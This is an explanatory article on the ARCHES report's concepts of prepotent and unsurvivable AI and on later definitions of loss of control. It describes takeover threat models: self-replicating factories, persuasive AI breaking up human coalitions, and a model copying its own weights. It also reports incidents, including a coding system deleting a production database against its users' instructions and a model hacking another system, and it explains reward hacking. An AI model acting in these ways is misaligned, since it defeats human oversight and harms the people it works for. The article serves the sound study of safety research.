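# Prepotent AI and Delegation Among Many People and Many AI Systems: The ARCHES Report of 2020

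## What the 2020 report set out to do

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a report on how technical AI research could lower the risk of human extinction. Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. Krueger worked at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, and the text is dated 11 June.

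The report runs to about a hundred pages before its bibliography. It opens by defining concepts, most importantly "prepotent AI", meaning AI that would transform the Earth and that no group of humans could stop. It then classifies the ways such a technology might kill everyone. Most of the text catalogues twenty-nine research directions, from tools for seeing inside an AI system to methods for letting a committee share control of one. Critch and Krueger sort the directions by how many people and how many AI systems each involves. For most of them, they sketch a scenario in which the research would help and point to existing work to build on.

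ARCHES also discusses how each research direction could do harm, which was unusual in computer science at the time. It quotes Hecht and colleagues, who in 2018 urged peer reviewers in computing to require that papers discuss their bad effects as well as their good ones. By its own account, the report would have been nearly empty if it had included only directions with no possible bad side effects.

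Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in extinction risk and wanted to know what technical problems it might raise. They did not try to show that extinction is likely or that preventing it should outrank every other aim, nor did they rank the twenty-nine research directions. Critch gave his reason in a September 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He wanted readers to work from the hypothesis, for a hundred pages, that AI could cause human extinction and that research could help. Readers could do that whether they put the chance of extinction at 30 percent, 1 percent or far lower.

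ARCHES makes only a short case for worrying about human extinction. Part of it uses Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have never yet happened. After n trials without such an event, the rule puts its chance at the next trial at 1/(n + 2). No natural event has wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of 1/102, or just under 1 percent, for the next century. From this Critch and Krueger infer that if humans die out within a hundred years, human activity will almost certainly have caused it. They call the estimate naive, and it is, because only a species that has survived can make it. A low natural risk also makes human activity the likely cause only if the human-made risks are much higher. On that point they rely on other writers, who list bioterrorism, climate change, nuclear winter and AI.

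Critch and Krueger also cite a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the survey's example. Respondents disagreed widely about when such machines would arrive, which Critch and Krueger took as a reason to start work early.

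### Existential safety

Critch and Krueger use "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction. This is narrower than common usage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularize the term "existential risk", applies it to anything that would permanently and drastically limit the potential of intelligent life from Earth. That would include a totalitarian regime that lasted forever or a future full of suffering, even if billions of people were alive.

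Critch and Krueger give two reasons for focusing on extinction: it is relatively concrete, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch added that he did not want arguments over whether some futures are worse than extinction to divide people who are trying to prevent grim futures. He proposed the term "societal-scale risk" for all very large dangers, whether or not they are as bad as extinction. He also thought computer scientists had an "allergy" to anything that looked vague, and whether humans still exist is about as clear a question as the subject allows.

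The report defines existential risk narrowly, as the risk of human extinction. It leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if every biological human had died but digital copies of human minds carried on, because Critch and Krueger suspected that the answer would make little difference to most research they could then propose. The larger drawback of the narrow definition is that a world in which people survive under permanent tyranny counts as existentially safe. Critch and Krueger accept this for the sake of focus, and expect many methods for averting extinction to help against other catastrophes too.

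ARCHES also distinguishes existential safety from ordinary AI safety. By Critch's account, "AI safety" became a respectable phrase around 2015 and 2016, and people who were really worried about extinction began to use it as a euphemism. He had several times heard colleagues say that steering a self-driving car was not really AI safety, even though such a car can run people over. In his view, safety usually concerns acute harm, which happens at one place and time and which engineers try to prevent. Extinction might instead play out over years, with many companies and governments each contributing a little. Preventing that has more in common with ethics, which he describes as principles that let many agents work together without ruining things for one another.

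Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten human survival. Solutions to present safety problems might carry over to stronger systems, or they might fail to and leave people with false confidence. Present problems that people don't classify as safety problems, such as fairness or accountability, could also become matters of human survival once the systems involved have enough power over the world. As an example of a solution that might carry over, Critch described a car trained on dry roads that encounters rain for the first time. A well-designed car would detect how far conditions had moved from those it was trained on and pull over. Humanity also has to stay within certain bounds while its surroundings change, and Critch thought the two problems shared some mathematics.

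### Alignment and superintelligence

The literature that Critch and Krueger were responding to uses two older terms. The first, "superintelligence", comes from Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skill. Bostrom left open whether it would be conscious and what it would run on, which could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things that no individual can. He pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

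Critch and Krueger accept that a superintelligence could probably be built and could plausibly threaten human survival. They do not base their analysis on superintelligence, because a machine with only some of the abilities on Bostrom's list might be as dangerous, and researchers who wait for one with all of them may wait too long.

"Alignment" is the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and it gets harder in that order. Critch asked his interviewer to imagine accepting a 1 percent risk of death in exchange for a doubled lifespan. Some people would agree at once and others would be horrified, so a system that accepted for everybody would be aligned with only the first group. He doubted that "alignment" had a clear meaning once many parties were involved. This unsettled at least one listener, who admitted in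 *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a response to the interview, to having assumed without ever examining the idea that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe.

### The five earlier agendas

Critch and Krueger compare their work with five research agendas published between 2014 and 2018. Critch had been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the earliest of the five, and Krueger had co-authored the latest.

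MIRI released the earliest of these agendas, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), on 23 December 2014 with a post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The paper asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers when they correct their mistakes. It called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Critch and Krueger credited Soares and Fallenstein with introducing the concept, although Critch said a few months later that it dated to 2002.

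*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out a broader programme, which came out of a 2015 conference and served as the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It covered jobs, liability law and autonomous weapons as well as computer science. Its technical questions fall under four headings: verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security against tampering, and control after the system starts running. Validity fails, for example, when a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its own container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

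Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, confined themselves to accidents, by which they meant unintended harm from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- It covers a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask the staff about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight).
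- It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits learned in an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

They deliberately set talk of superintelligence aside, on the grounds that it invites speculation and that accidents can be studied without it.

The remaining two agendas focus more on a single technique or family of techniques. Taylor and colleagues (2016) described eight research areas, some meant to give a learning system the right objective and others to limit the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed using human feedback to build a model of what people want, then training a system by trial and error to score well against that model.

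Critch and Krueger criticize four of the five agendas for not directly addressing AI systems that serve several stakeholders. A stakeholder is a person, or an institution unified enough to be treated as one, on whose behalf a system acts. The fifth agenda, by Russell and colleagues, includes questions about law and ethics that can be read as questions about many stakeholders. Critch and Krueger also find no direct discussion of existential risk in any of the five. To illustrate this, Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending that extinction from AI is a ridiculous idea, because nothing in the paper would conflict with that view. He meant this partly as praise, since the paper had made safety research acceptable to people who would have been put off by talk of extinction.

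The complaint about stakeholders is fair but easy to overstate, because earlier work does discuss situations with more than one agent. Soares and Fallenstein discuss how a program should choose when it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expect networked AI systems to need ways of deciding which others to trust. Amodei and colleagues come closest to addressing the complaint. They write that avoiding side effects is really a stand-in for avoiding "negative externalities", harms that fall on other people, and that ideally a system would understand everyone affected and not damage their interests. But this is one suggestion among several for one of their five problems, and the main method they cite for it has a single agent helping a single human. Critch and Krueger found a lack of research on systems that answer to several people who want different things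 from them.

### AI systems and AI technology

Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and so may the people who built them. The definition covers a single program that recommends films, a robot, a group of trading programs that bid against one another, and what the authors call "societies of machines". They avoid the word "agent" as a general label because they do not want their arguments to depend on machines having beliefs or desires.

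Critch and Krueger include loose collectives, which Bostrom ruled out because a collective is not an intellect. A catastrophe can therefore count as the work of an AI system even if no single machine in that system was especially clever or did anything remarkable.

In the interview, Critch added a distinction between an AI system and an AI technology. Systems can be counted, while a technology comes in amounts. He compared a technology to butter spread on "the toast of civilization", and a system to a strawberry placed on the toast, which becomes jam once others copy and modify it. A developer may examine one system, correctly judge that it poses no threat, and release it without considering what happens when thousands of altered copies are running for thousands of owners.

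All the self-driving cars in the world are a technology, but an analyst can also treat them as one large system with many builders. Critch said that switching between these views takes real mental effort and that he tried to go back and forth. The report sorts its research by the number of systems involved, which is harder when the same fleet of cars may count as one system or as a million. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that both counts can be useful and that the choice depends on the problem.

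## Prepotent AI: change that humans cannot stop

Critch and Krueger apply the word "prepotent" to both AI systems and AI technologies, so it could describe a single machine or a program running in a million places under a million owners. In ordinary English the word means very powerful or predominant. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he picked it because it was uncommon but still a word. Related words in several Romance languages mean arrogant or despotic, which is narrower than he and Krueger intended.

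### The definition

An AI system or technology is prepotent, relative to humanity, if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat (currently the Earth) in a way that is both:

- "at least as impactful as humanity", meaning that it would change the world no less than humans have changed the Earth so far, counting events like the agricultural and industrial revolutions; and
- "unstoppable to humanity", meaning that no collective of humans existing at the time would have the ability to reverse or stop those effects, even if everyone in it were suddenly "in unanimous agreement that the transformation should be reversed or stopped".

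Critch and Krueger add a rule to the unstoppability condition: "merely altering the nature of the transformative impact" does not count as stopping it.

The size condition covers only an AI's effects on the world, not how clever the AI is, what it is for, or whether it has goals. It is hard to meet, since humans have cleared forests, dammed rivers and changed the atmosphere.

The unstoppability condition requires that no group of people, not even everyone alive acting together, could stop or reverse the change. A technology that no single government could stop, but that all governments together could, is therefore not prepotent. Neither is one whose changes people could halt but not reverse. Prepotence is relative to humanity, so it depends on human abilities as well as the machine's. Critch and Krueger point out that wild animals cannot contend with humans' industrial expansion, and in that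 sense human industry is prepotent relative to them.

Critch and Krueger allow that after the deployment of a prepotent AI, humans might still "channel or direct the impact in some way", even though they could no longer stop the transformation. Similarly, villagers below a broken dam might dig a channel that sends the water past their houses, but they could not stop the flood.

The definition leaves unclear how much people can alter a transformation before they have stopped it. Suppose that nobody can shut down a set of self-building factories, but people can instruct them to build on the Moon instead. Redirecting all of the factories would end the transformation of the Earth, which seems to count as stopping it. Redirecting half of them would probably only alter it.

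An AI system is prepotent if it transforms the Earth and humans cannot stop the transformation. People often describe prepotent AI as "AI that cannot be switched off", but a system can be prepotent even if someone switches it off. For example, an AI system might design a new microbe and have it released into the oceans before an engineer shuts the system down. If the microbe keeps spreading and nobody can stop it before it remakes the Earth, the AI was prepotent. A computer worm that no one can ever remove from the world's old computers, but that does almost nothing there, isn't prepotent because it changes too little.

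An older warning is closer to the idea of change that humans cannot stop. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" because they act too fast for people to gather the facts they would need. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could switch it off at any time, but unsalable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

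The definition also doesn't require harm. Critch described an AI that builds infrastructure around the world to look after people's health and education, and that no one can stop. Some people would find it frightening and others would think it had taken good care of everybody, but it would be prepotent either way. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "unsurvivable" if it brings about conditions in which humans cannot live.

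### Technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen

Critch and Krueger answer "probably yes" to the question of whether anyone could build prepotent AI. They argue that humans are a product of random evolution, and that there is no reason why something else could not surpass them at controlling their surroundings. This argument shows only that prepotent AI is possible in principle. They then name three kinds of ability that might be enough to make an AI system prepotent.

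The most demanding is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new and independent research and engineering. An AI system with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent. It might also become prepotent itself, by expanding its own activities until humans are in the position that wild animals are now in relative to human industry. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a little factory that makes more little factories, invents its own materials, and builds robots to mine for more. Humans protect their industries with weapons, and a process like this could do the same, so it might have nuclear missiles aimed at people by the time they wanted to stop it.

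Replication speed alone could make an AI system prepotent, even if it were stupid in other respects. The system would only have to copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that destroys a large animal. The virus takes the animal's cells apart for material to make more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem. Critch suspected that the machine equivalent would need nanotechnology and found it less plausible than the self-building factories, though he held no strong position.

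An AI system with social acumen could persuade nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger offer the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to one man's highly influential speech at a time of geopolitical unrest. This shows that words can move a nation to catastrophe, but not that the result is unstoppable, since other humans defeated Hitler. Critch's own scenario goes further: a persuasive AI wins public office, brokers deals between countries, and becomes so embedded in everyone's arrangements that no one can act against it.

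None of these abilities amounts to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires outdoing the best human brains in practically every field. A system that replicates fast may be bad at everything else, and a persuasive system needs no engineering skill. A technologically autonomous system needs neither social skill nor general wisdom, but it is still close to superintelligence. It must outdo all the world's best researchers combined, which is a stricter requirement within science and engineering than Bostrom's. Readers who doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence would doubt that anyone will build this system for many of the same reasons. The other two abilities better support the claim that danger could arrive before superintelligence.

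Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable because almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and resist interference. This argument works best for machines that resemble rational agents with goals. Critch and Krueger also avoided the concept of superintelligence because they wanted a definition based on effects, which can cover things without goals, such as a virus.

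One reader of ARCHES, in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, wondered whether a superintelligence that was not prepotent made sense. The definitions allow for one, because prepotence depends on what happens when people use a system, not on the system's intelligence alone. A superintelligence that only checked proofs on a sealed computer would leave the Earth as it was, though it might not stay sealed.

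Researchers have since tested for abilities that resemble two of the three. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 recent studies by how well each measured what it was meant to and how far its results would apply in the real world. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the only two studies had opposing results, and the evidence for persuasion "weakly plausible". These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the chance that AI has the ability. They are also already dated, since they cover systems available up to mid-2025.

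Such studies also test for less than Critch and Krueger had in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers. At the time of the review, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on their own. Even a model that could do both would have shown only that it can replicate, whereas prepotence by this route requires replicating faster than everyone on Earth can respond.

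### Transformative AI and the order of events

Prepotent AI is a subset of "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky introduced that term in 2016 at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, for AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Critch liked the concept because it concerns an AI's impact and not what the AI is trying to do. He thought one might argue that the internet is a transformative technology.

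Critch and Krueger say that transformative AI "roughly corresponds" to the size condition in their definition of prepotent AI. Taken literally, their condition is harder to meet, because it compares the AI's effects with everything humans have done to the Earth, not just with the agricultural or industrial revolution. On either reading, all prepotent AI is transformative, but humans could stop some transformative AI.

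ARCHES then defines "deployment events". A prepotent AI deployment event happens when someone deploys an AI that is already prepotent, or when an AI already in use becomes prepotent. ARCHES counts both because humanity loses control to a similar degree from that moment on. It defines transformative and unsurvivable deployment events in the same way.

Since each category lies inside the one before, the events can only come in one order, though two or all three may coincide:

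1. AI in use becomes transformative. A vast change will occur, but humans might still be able to stop or reverse it.
2. AI in use becomes prepotent. Humans can no longer stop or reverse the change, and at most they can steer it.
3. AI in use becomes unsurvivable. Humans can no longer prevent their extinction.

Critch and Krueger imagine a case in which an AI system becomes prepotent after its release. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine-learning software. The system lacks some key cognitive ability, so it isn't prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither product was prepotent when it was released, and a careful inspection of either one at that time could have found nothing wrong.

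An AI system could also become prepotent without any change to its software. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described dependence as a major way for a technology to become prepotent, because people come to use it for so much that they can no longer remove it. By then they may have closed the offices, forgotten the skills and scrapped the equipment that would have let them manage without it. A developer who wants to rule out prepotence would have to keep checking after release, and would have to look at society as well as the program.

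### Four test cases

Critch's example of an AI that is transformative but not prepotent is a robot that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that they soon cover every roof. People hardly need fossil fuels any more, states depend less on one another for energy, and geopolitics changes. But people could stop the robot if everyone agreed not to answer the door. The example fits the distinction, although it is an easy case. Each household gains from cheap power, so nobody has much reason to want the robot gone, and people would lose only the panels if they stopped it.

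Electricity is a harder case. Critch asked his interviewer to suppose that all humans decided today never to use it again. He thought they could probably manage this, with great difficulty, so electricity would not meet the unstoppability condition. But hospitals, water pumps and the food supply run on electricity, and giving it up at once would kill a great many people. The definition refers only to "the ability" to stop a change and sets no limit on the harm done by stopping it. Under a strict reading, a technology would still be stoppable even if people could end it only by sacrificing half of humanity.

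That reading is hard to reconcile with Critch's remark about dependence. Dependence mostly works by increasing what people would lose by stopping. If those losses never count, dependence alone can hardly make anything prepotent, except where people no longer have the knowledge or equipment to stop at all. If they do count, someone has to say how much loss is too much, and electricity might already exceed that limit.

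The clearest analogy for prepotence is a virus in a body, with the body standing for humanity. The virus transforms its surroundings, and in a fatal infection the body cannot stop it. The body's cells already work together about as closely as anything does, so more cooperation would not help, and the outcome depends on speed. One difference is that a doctor can treat a patient from outside, but there is no one outside humanity to help it.

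The last case concerns data centres. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This gives OpenAI control over the jobs it runs but not over the technology, since the order does not affect a stolen copy on someone else's computers or a similar model at another company.

Suppose an operator halts a data centre while copies of the same AI keep running in a thousand others. The remaining copies don't by themselves make the AI prepotent. If each copy has an owner who can switch it off, and all the owners agree to do so, humanity can quickly stop them all. Large numbers of copies make an AI prepotent only if something puts them beyond everyone's reach. For example, people might not know which machines the copies are on, or the copies might spread faster than people can find them. The transformation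 might also continue after people have switched off every copy.

Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that owners could safely shut down or destroy nearly all machines. They mentioned the internet as an exception, because it has no owner and is hard to shut down by legitimate means. Much of the later political discussion is still about off switches. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu, reports that in August 2026 lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Meta had just disclosed that one of its models, still in development, had hacked another organisation's system over the internet. A kill switch could stop that model, but it would matter for prepotence only if people had working switches for all similar models and used them before the models' effects could continue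 on their own.

### The unanimity problem

The hardest case for the definition is a technology that humans could stop by acting together but never do. For example, automated companies might take over most of the world's mining and manufacturing and slowly poison the air. Every country makes money from the companies but would be better off if all countries shut them down. None wants to go first, and the talks drag on for decades. The technology is still not prepotent, however much damage it does, because people could stop the change if they all agreed to.

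Prepotence, the report's central concept, seems to leave out the kind of disaster that worries Critch most, which is a failure of coordination. He told the Future of Life Institute that extinction is most likely to come about through externalities, or harms that fall on others. Externalities are the classic case of people failing to stop something they could stop together. He even used climate change as his example of something humanity has not lost control of, because people would succeed in stopping it if they all agreed to.

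The best reply is that the failure to coordinate comes before the technology becomes prepotent. While people argue, the automated companies grow, the old factories rust, and the skills to run them disappear, so by the time everyone agrees, it is too late. On this view, the definition marks the point after which coordination is useless. The order of deployment events fits this view because it allows for a period when AI is transformative but still stoppable. The story of Groups A and B fits too, since they fail to coordinate while neither has prepotent technology. Critch and Krueger also note that humans could all agree never to create prepotent AI, an agreement that would have to come before the technology exists.

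Without the unanimity clause, almost anything that people quarrel about, including car traffic, would count as unstoppable, and being unstoppable would not be special to AI.

But the reply only covers cases in which the chance to stop runs out. Critch and Krueger knew that it might not, and they mention "extinctive" AI, which would lead to human extinction even though humans could have prevented it at every point along the way. They decided not to focus on it and classified it as a kind of prepotent AI. That works for a case in which humans cannot stop the transformation and could survive it but fail to. But if people could have shut down the automated companies at any time, those companies were never prepotent, even if everyone dies.

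The definition can still cover this case, because the survivors become less able to stop anything as people die and institutions collapse. At some point even the unanimous agreement of everyone left would not be enough, and the technology becomes prepotent. Almost any extinction through a continuing AI-driven change would pass through prepotence in this way, but in some cases only shortly before the end, when nobody could use the warning. Someone who wants to prevent such an outcome would do better to watch how dependence grows and how hard agreement is getting than to wait for signs that the threshold is near.

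The meaning of "unanimous agreement" is also unclear. Critch's persuasive politician is meant to be prepotent. Whenever people try to organise against it, it whispers, threatens or makes offers until their alliance breaks up. Everyone wants it to stop, but "nobody can manage to coordinate long enough to stop it". This counts as prepotence only if unanimous agreement means that everyone wants the change to end, whether or not they have managed to organise. By that definition, climate change could also count as unstoppable, since everyone could want it to end while each country waits for the others to act, but Critch counts it as stoppable.

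Perhaps the difference is that the politician actively defeats every attempt to organise, whereas with climate change people's own incentives hold them back. This distinction is sensible, but it isn't in the written definition and would be hard to apply. An AI technology might prevent cooperation without communicating with anyone, by making it more profitable for each country to refuse. If that counts as defeating people's attempts, then many coordination failures are cases of prepotence, and if it doesn't, the automated companies remain outside the definition.

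### Later definitions of loss of control

Official texts of 2025 and 2026 mostly discuss these dangers as "loss of control", a phrase with no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, compares a range of definitions. The widest official definition is in the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it in full. It covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

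Stix and colleagues point out that this definition arguably covers events that have already happened. One coding system wiped a company's entire production database after its users had told it not to change anything. The users had failed to direct it reliably, but regaining control was simple, so the event was nowhere near prepotence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether a very costly recovery counted. Prepotence corresponds only to "impossible". An AI technology that was as deeply embedded as electricity, and that people could give up only with terrible harm, could qualify as loss of control under the 2026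 wording without being prepotent.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plan on this difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. It adds that even when regaining control is impossible, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe. Critch and Krueger likewise separate the question of whether humans can stop a change from whether they survive it.

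Most of these definitions are about control of AI systems, while prepotence is about the change AI makes to the world. The closest definition that Stix and colleagues collected comes from the Gladstone Action Plan of 2024, which describes an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". That definition still involves one very capable system, whereas prepotence as Critch and Krueger define it might arise from many ordinary systems together.

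The texts also differ over who loses control and how. For Uuk and colleagues, control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer their system, which could happen while a government can still shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. It treats "passive" loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily to oversee it, as a separate matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* more broadly covers scenarios with one system or many, deliberate release by humans, and a gradual process in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Critch and Krueger's definition includes all of these, provided the change is large enough and nobody can stop it.

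Stix and colleagues propose sorting loss of control by degree. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They classify each scenario by severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The resulting categories are "deviation" for minor and easily contained events, "bounded" loss of control for great but containable damage, and "strict" loss of control for events such as extinction.

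Prepotence resembles extreme persistence, except that Critch and Krueger assume that everyone agrees to stop the process, whereas Stix and colleagues list coordination failures among the things that make a harmful process hard to interrupt. Critch's benevolent builder of hospitals and schools would be as persistent as possible and might do no harm. It would have no natural place on Stix and colleagues' graph, because they used the same estimate of economic damage for both persistence and severity, which makes every scenario on the graph exactly as persistent as it is severe.

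*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts most sharply with the unanimity clause. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a government that cannot get the votes for any bill has lost control, even though it still exists and nobody has overpowered it. The paper describes humanity as an entity with "no defined locus of authority", whose goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. Supposing that all humans suddenly agree assumes away the main obstacle to humanity having control in this sense.

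On this account, people who could shut down the automated companies together, but cannot reach a decision, have already lost some control, even if the AI is not superintelligent and has gained no control itself. Chin and colleagues think humanity can sometimes act as one, as with the ban on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. They also accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and comes in degrees. Their definition covers the failure to reach a decision, which Critch and Krueger's leaves out, but it does not identify the point after which even a unanimous decision would come too late.

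## Unsurvivable AI and the human fragility argument

Humans might survive the deployment of a prepotent AI. Critch and Krueger call such an AI "unsurvivable" only if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that a technology would become unsurvivable in 2085 if humans were doomed from that year on, even if the last of them died later.

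Critch and Krueger leave open what it means to "bring about" such conditions. If an AI system designs a program to run factories, and the factories ruin the atmosphere, it is unclear whether the system that designed the program counts as unsurvivable too. They point out that anyone who claims a system is safe in this sense has to settle that question first.

### The name "misaligned prepotent AI"

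ARCHES mostly calls unsurvivable AI "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. Alignment comes in degrees, so Critch and Krueger needed a threshold for misalignment, and they chose human extinction. They treat the two terms as equivalent on the grounds that any unsurvivable system is automatically prepotent. Such a system would clearly be unstoppable, since people who could stop the change could save themselves. It is less clear that the change would be large enough. An AI-designed disease might kill every human and leave the forests, oceans and air much as they were. It would meet the size condition only if humanity's disappearance counts as a transformation of the Earth, which is plausible, but Critch and Krueger don't say so.

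Critch soon had doubts about the name "misaligned prepotent AI". He told the Future of Life Institute in September 2020 that the choice had been tough and that he had considered "unsurvivable prepotent AI". Some people who read the draft preferred "misaligned", and Krueger tended to think about alignment in a similar way. Critch disliked the value judgment in the name. If only extinction counts as misalignment, then an AI that keeps all of humanity in cages forever isn't misaligned. "Unsurvivable" describes what happens to people without implying that every other outcome is fine.

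### Extinctive AI

Unsurvivable AI is a subset of prepotent AI, which is a subset of transformative AI. Critch's solar-panel robot is only transformative, his unstoppable AI that builds hospitals and schools is also prepotent, and an unstoppable microbe that used up the oxygen in the air would be all three.

Critch and Krueger place "extinctive" AI between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. It leads to human extinction even though the Earth stays habitable and humans could have prevented the extinction all along. They describe such an extinction as "somehow willful" and warn that "human extinction" in ARCHES sometimes has to mean involuntary extinction.

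Suppose people come to prefer AI companions to one another and stop having children. Food and clean air are plentiful, and any couple could reverse the trend, but the population still falls to zero. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans, and it leaves out falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman think killing is more abrupt and therefore arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing".

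In a 2024 essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch wrote that he expected "industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries become able to sustain an economy without any humans, and people then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some mixture of these. He gave a 44 percent chance to a version of this that occurs between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the following decade. He expected this because a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of humans would be "okay with that". Everyone acting together could prevent such an extinction for a long time, but the people who are okay with it would not join in, and the others would hardly consider their own deaths willful.

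### The argument step by step

Critch and Krueger did not pursue extinctive AI, partly because they suspected that prepotent AI is unsurvivable by default, in which case the categories in between matter less. They call their reasoning the human fragility argument, and it has four premises:

1. Humans can live only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water and chemically complex food, they tolerate a small range of temperature, pressure and radiation, and many common compounds poison them.
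2. Machines can work far outside those limits. Engineers already build machines that run under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can stay alive only with the help of other machines.
3. Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale, and humans can't stop or reverse the change.
4. Many kinds of change, if they go on long enough, will violate at least one of the conditions that humans need.

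ARCHES concludes that most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone, so if people deployed a prepotent AI without any effort to make it safe, it would probably lead to one of those states. Yudkowsky, Shulman, Shanahan and Bostrom had argued much the same earlier.

The argument depends on the premise that machines can operate in conditions humans cannot survive. A human industry that used up the world's oxygen would stop when its workers began to suffocate, but an automated one could keep going long after the air became unbreathable.

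The fourth premise is that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but there are many routes, and one is enough. Suppose that human life depends on 20 separate conditions and that an unstoppable change has a 10 percent chance of violating each. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 conditions hold is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so the probability of extinction is about 88 percent. If the chance for each condition is only 1 percent, the probability of extinction falls to about 18 percent. A long list of human needs is therefore weak evidence that extinction is likely without some estimate of how likely the AI is to disturb each one. Critch and Krueger give no such estimates. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because an AI designed to protect the air would probably protect the water too.

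Critch told the Future of Life Institute that increasing the amount of almost any chemical element on Earth would kill humans. Unless people moved to a space colony, he said, they would survive only if a prepotent AI passed through a "keyhole" of futures in which every such variable stays within human limits.

Critch and Krueger anticipate the objection that the conditions for human life can't be so hard to maintain, since they have held for as long as humans have existed. They note that over the past century human activity has come to threaten human survival as a side effect, and that AI would widen the range of possible changes and speed them up. Still, the only transformation of the size they have in mind is the one humans have made, and humans have survived it so far. That may be a poor guide to what machines would do, because the people who made those changes, unlike machines, needed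 breathable air.

### From random systems to systems that people build

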